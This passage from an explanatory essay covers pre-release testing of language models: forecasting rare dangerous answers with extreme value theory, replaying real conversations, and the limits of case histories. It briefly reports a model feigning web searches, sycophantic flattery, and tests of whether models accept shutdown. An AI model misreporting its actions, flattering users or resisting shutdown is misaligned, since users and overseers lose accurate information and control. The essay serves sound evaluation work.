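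That number matters because "most" could be true even if the fix had worked quite well. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and nearly a year has passed since. If there were 10 incidents before that date and 30 after it, the weekly rate would have fallen from 1.1 to 0.6, and the rate per mile would have fallen further because the fleet was driving more. School buses hardly run in the summer, though, so several months without a citation are weaker evidence that the fix worked. The later incidents do show that the fix was incomplete.

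### Forecasting rare answers

One obstacle to finding such problems in a language model before release is scale. A test might contain a thousand prompts, while a popular model receives billions a day, so an answer that never appears in the test can still appear many times in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to predict such answers from a small test.

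The five-step method relies on the fact that a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that the model refuses today may produce dangerous instructions once in 5,000 attempts, but a tester who sees only the refusal will record a pass. Estimating the probability of a bad answer lets the tester distinguish prompts that come close to eliciting one from those that have almost no chance.

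1. Collect test prompts from the same source as the prompts expected in use.
2. For each prompt, estimate the probability $p$ of the unwanted answer. The tester can have the model answer many times and count the bad answers. If the unwanted answer is one exact sentence, the tester can instead calculate $p$ from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word.
3. Take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and convert each $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
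4. Fit a straight line $\psi(n) = c + d\,\ln n$, where $\psi(n)$ is the score that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds.
5. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score back with $p = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is approximately straight at the top end.

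Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts suggests that one prompt in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing a bad answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. Then $-\ln p$ falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. A straight line means it falls by another quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

| Number of prompts | $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt | Chance of a bad answer to that prompt |
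|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |

If this model answered each of the 1,000 test prompts once, it would probably give no bad answers. The 3/n rule would then put an upper bound of 0.3% on its rate of bad answers, or 3,000 per million. The forecast is more specific, but it depends on the line staying straight.

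The worst prompt is only part of the risk. Many prompts with a small chance each can add up, so Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer among all $n$ prompts:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

To check the forecasts, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They ran four 2024 versions of Claude on these prompts, using between 100 and 1,000 as the test and between 10,000 and 90,000 others as a simulated deployment. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 72% of cases, and in 86% of cases when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off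 by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error because they make a model look safer than it is.

These forecasts were for the probability of one exact sentence, which is often tiny. In a smaller experiment, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer each prompt at least 100 times and counted the answers that contained a key piece of information. The forecasts there were off by an average factor of only about 1.5.

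Jones and colleagues also tried the method on a different kind of behaviour, using 100,000 sets of standing instructions that gave a model a role such as medical or sales assistant. The model answered multiple-choice questions, for instance about whether to accept a change that would temporarily shut it down. Forecasts of the highest probability of the undesirable choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. They note that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in a more open situation.

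In all these experiments, the "deployment" prompts came from the same source as the test prompts, so the assumption that future prompts resemble past ones held by design. In real use, that assumption can fail because attackers adapt to a model's refusals and people find new things to ask. GPT-4o's users, for example, had moved towards asking for personal advice within about a year. A trial with early users provides realistic prompts, but only from the time of the trial.

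How far the line is extended also matters. The experiments extended it at most a thousandfold, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extending it a millionfold. In the example, $-\ln p$ drops by 25% at each tenfold step, so the worst prompt in a billion would have a 29% chance of a bad answer. If it dropped by 15% instead, the chance would be 7%. The tester has only ten points for telling these slopes apart.

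The method would not have prevented the flattery in OpenAI's April update, because flattery was common in the new model and the tester has to specify an unwanted answer before estimating how likely it is. The method is better suited to dangers people have already identified, such as instructions for making a poison.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can get more realistic prompts by reusing conversations that people have already had with an older model. They remove details that identify the user, cut the conversation off just before the old model's last answer and have the new model answer instead. A person or a program then checks the new answer. Because these prompts come from real conversations, they contain fewer signs that they are a test.

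OpenAI calls such tests production evaluations. In December 2025 its researchers described a fault they had found this way in GPT-5.1 before its release. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information, which a tester would be unlikely to think of checking for. OpenAI applied a similar idea to longer work in its simulation with GPT-6 Astra on real Codex tasks.

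A replay also gives a rate that the developer can check after release. Suppose a new model misleads the user in 30 of 100,000 replayed conversations. The predicted rate is 0.03%, though because of sampling error the true rate could be between about 0.02% and 0.04%. If the program that checked the replays later finds a rate of 0.06% in a large sample of real use, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Either people are asking for different things, or the model behaves differently when it has taken part in the whole conversation. The developer has to use the same program both times, because a stricter one could double the measured rate even if the model's behaviour hadn't changed.

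The second explanation points to the method's main weakness. In a replay, the new model is given earlier answers written by the old model, and the user never responds to the new model's answer. Replaying one answer can therefore reveal flattery in that answer, but not its effect on the rest of the conversation. For example, a flattering model may encourage someone to keep going with a bad plan for another 20 messages, but the replayed conversation contains only the messages that the user sent to a less flattering model.

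Tasks that involve other people or computers are harder still. If the new model sends an email that the old one did not, the record contains no reply, so another program has to generate one. The developer of a new kind of product has no conversations to replay.

### What use reveals, and what case histories leave out

Observing a system in use shows how people change its inputs and act on its outputs. Examples include the light in the room where a nurse took the photograph in Thailand and a remote assistant's mistake in Austin. A tester who thought of either one could have included it in a test. But a test before release can't measure how often such things will happen in the following year, because that depends on what people do once they have the system.

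People observing a system in use also need a way to notice its failures. Austin's school buses had cameras that recorded passing vehicles, and ChatGPT's users could see the flattery. If an eye-screening system wrongly clears a patient, the patient may not notice anything for years, and by then nobody may connect the damage with the screening. Such a system can appear to do well in use because nobody checks its negative results against a specialist's.

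Case histories have the opposite bias, because people usually write them after something has gone wrong. If 1,000 systems pass their tests and 20 then fail in public, all 20 resulting articles will describe a test that missed something. Someone who reads only those articles can learn how tests fail, but not how often they do.

After photographs were rejected in the Thai clinics, researchers ran a field study there that many accounts leave out, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. The deep-learning system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the images, and both raised false alarms about equally often. The paper still warns that anyone who introduces such a system on a large scale has to take the clinics' working conditions into account.
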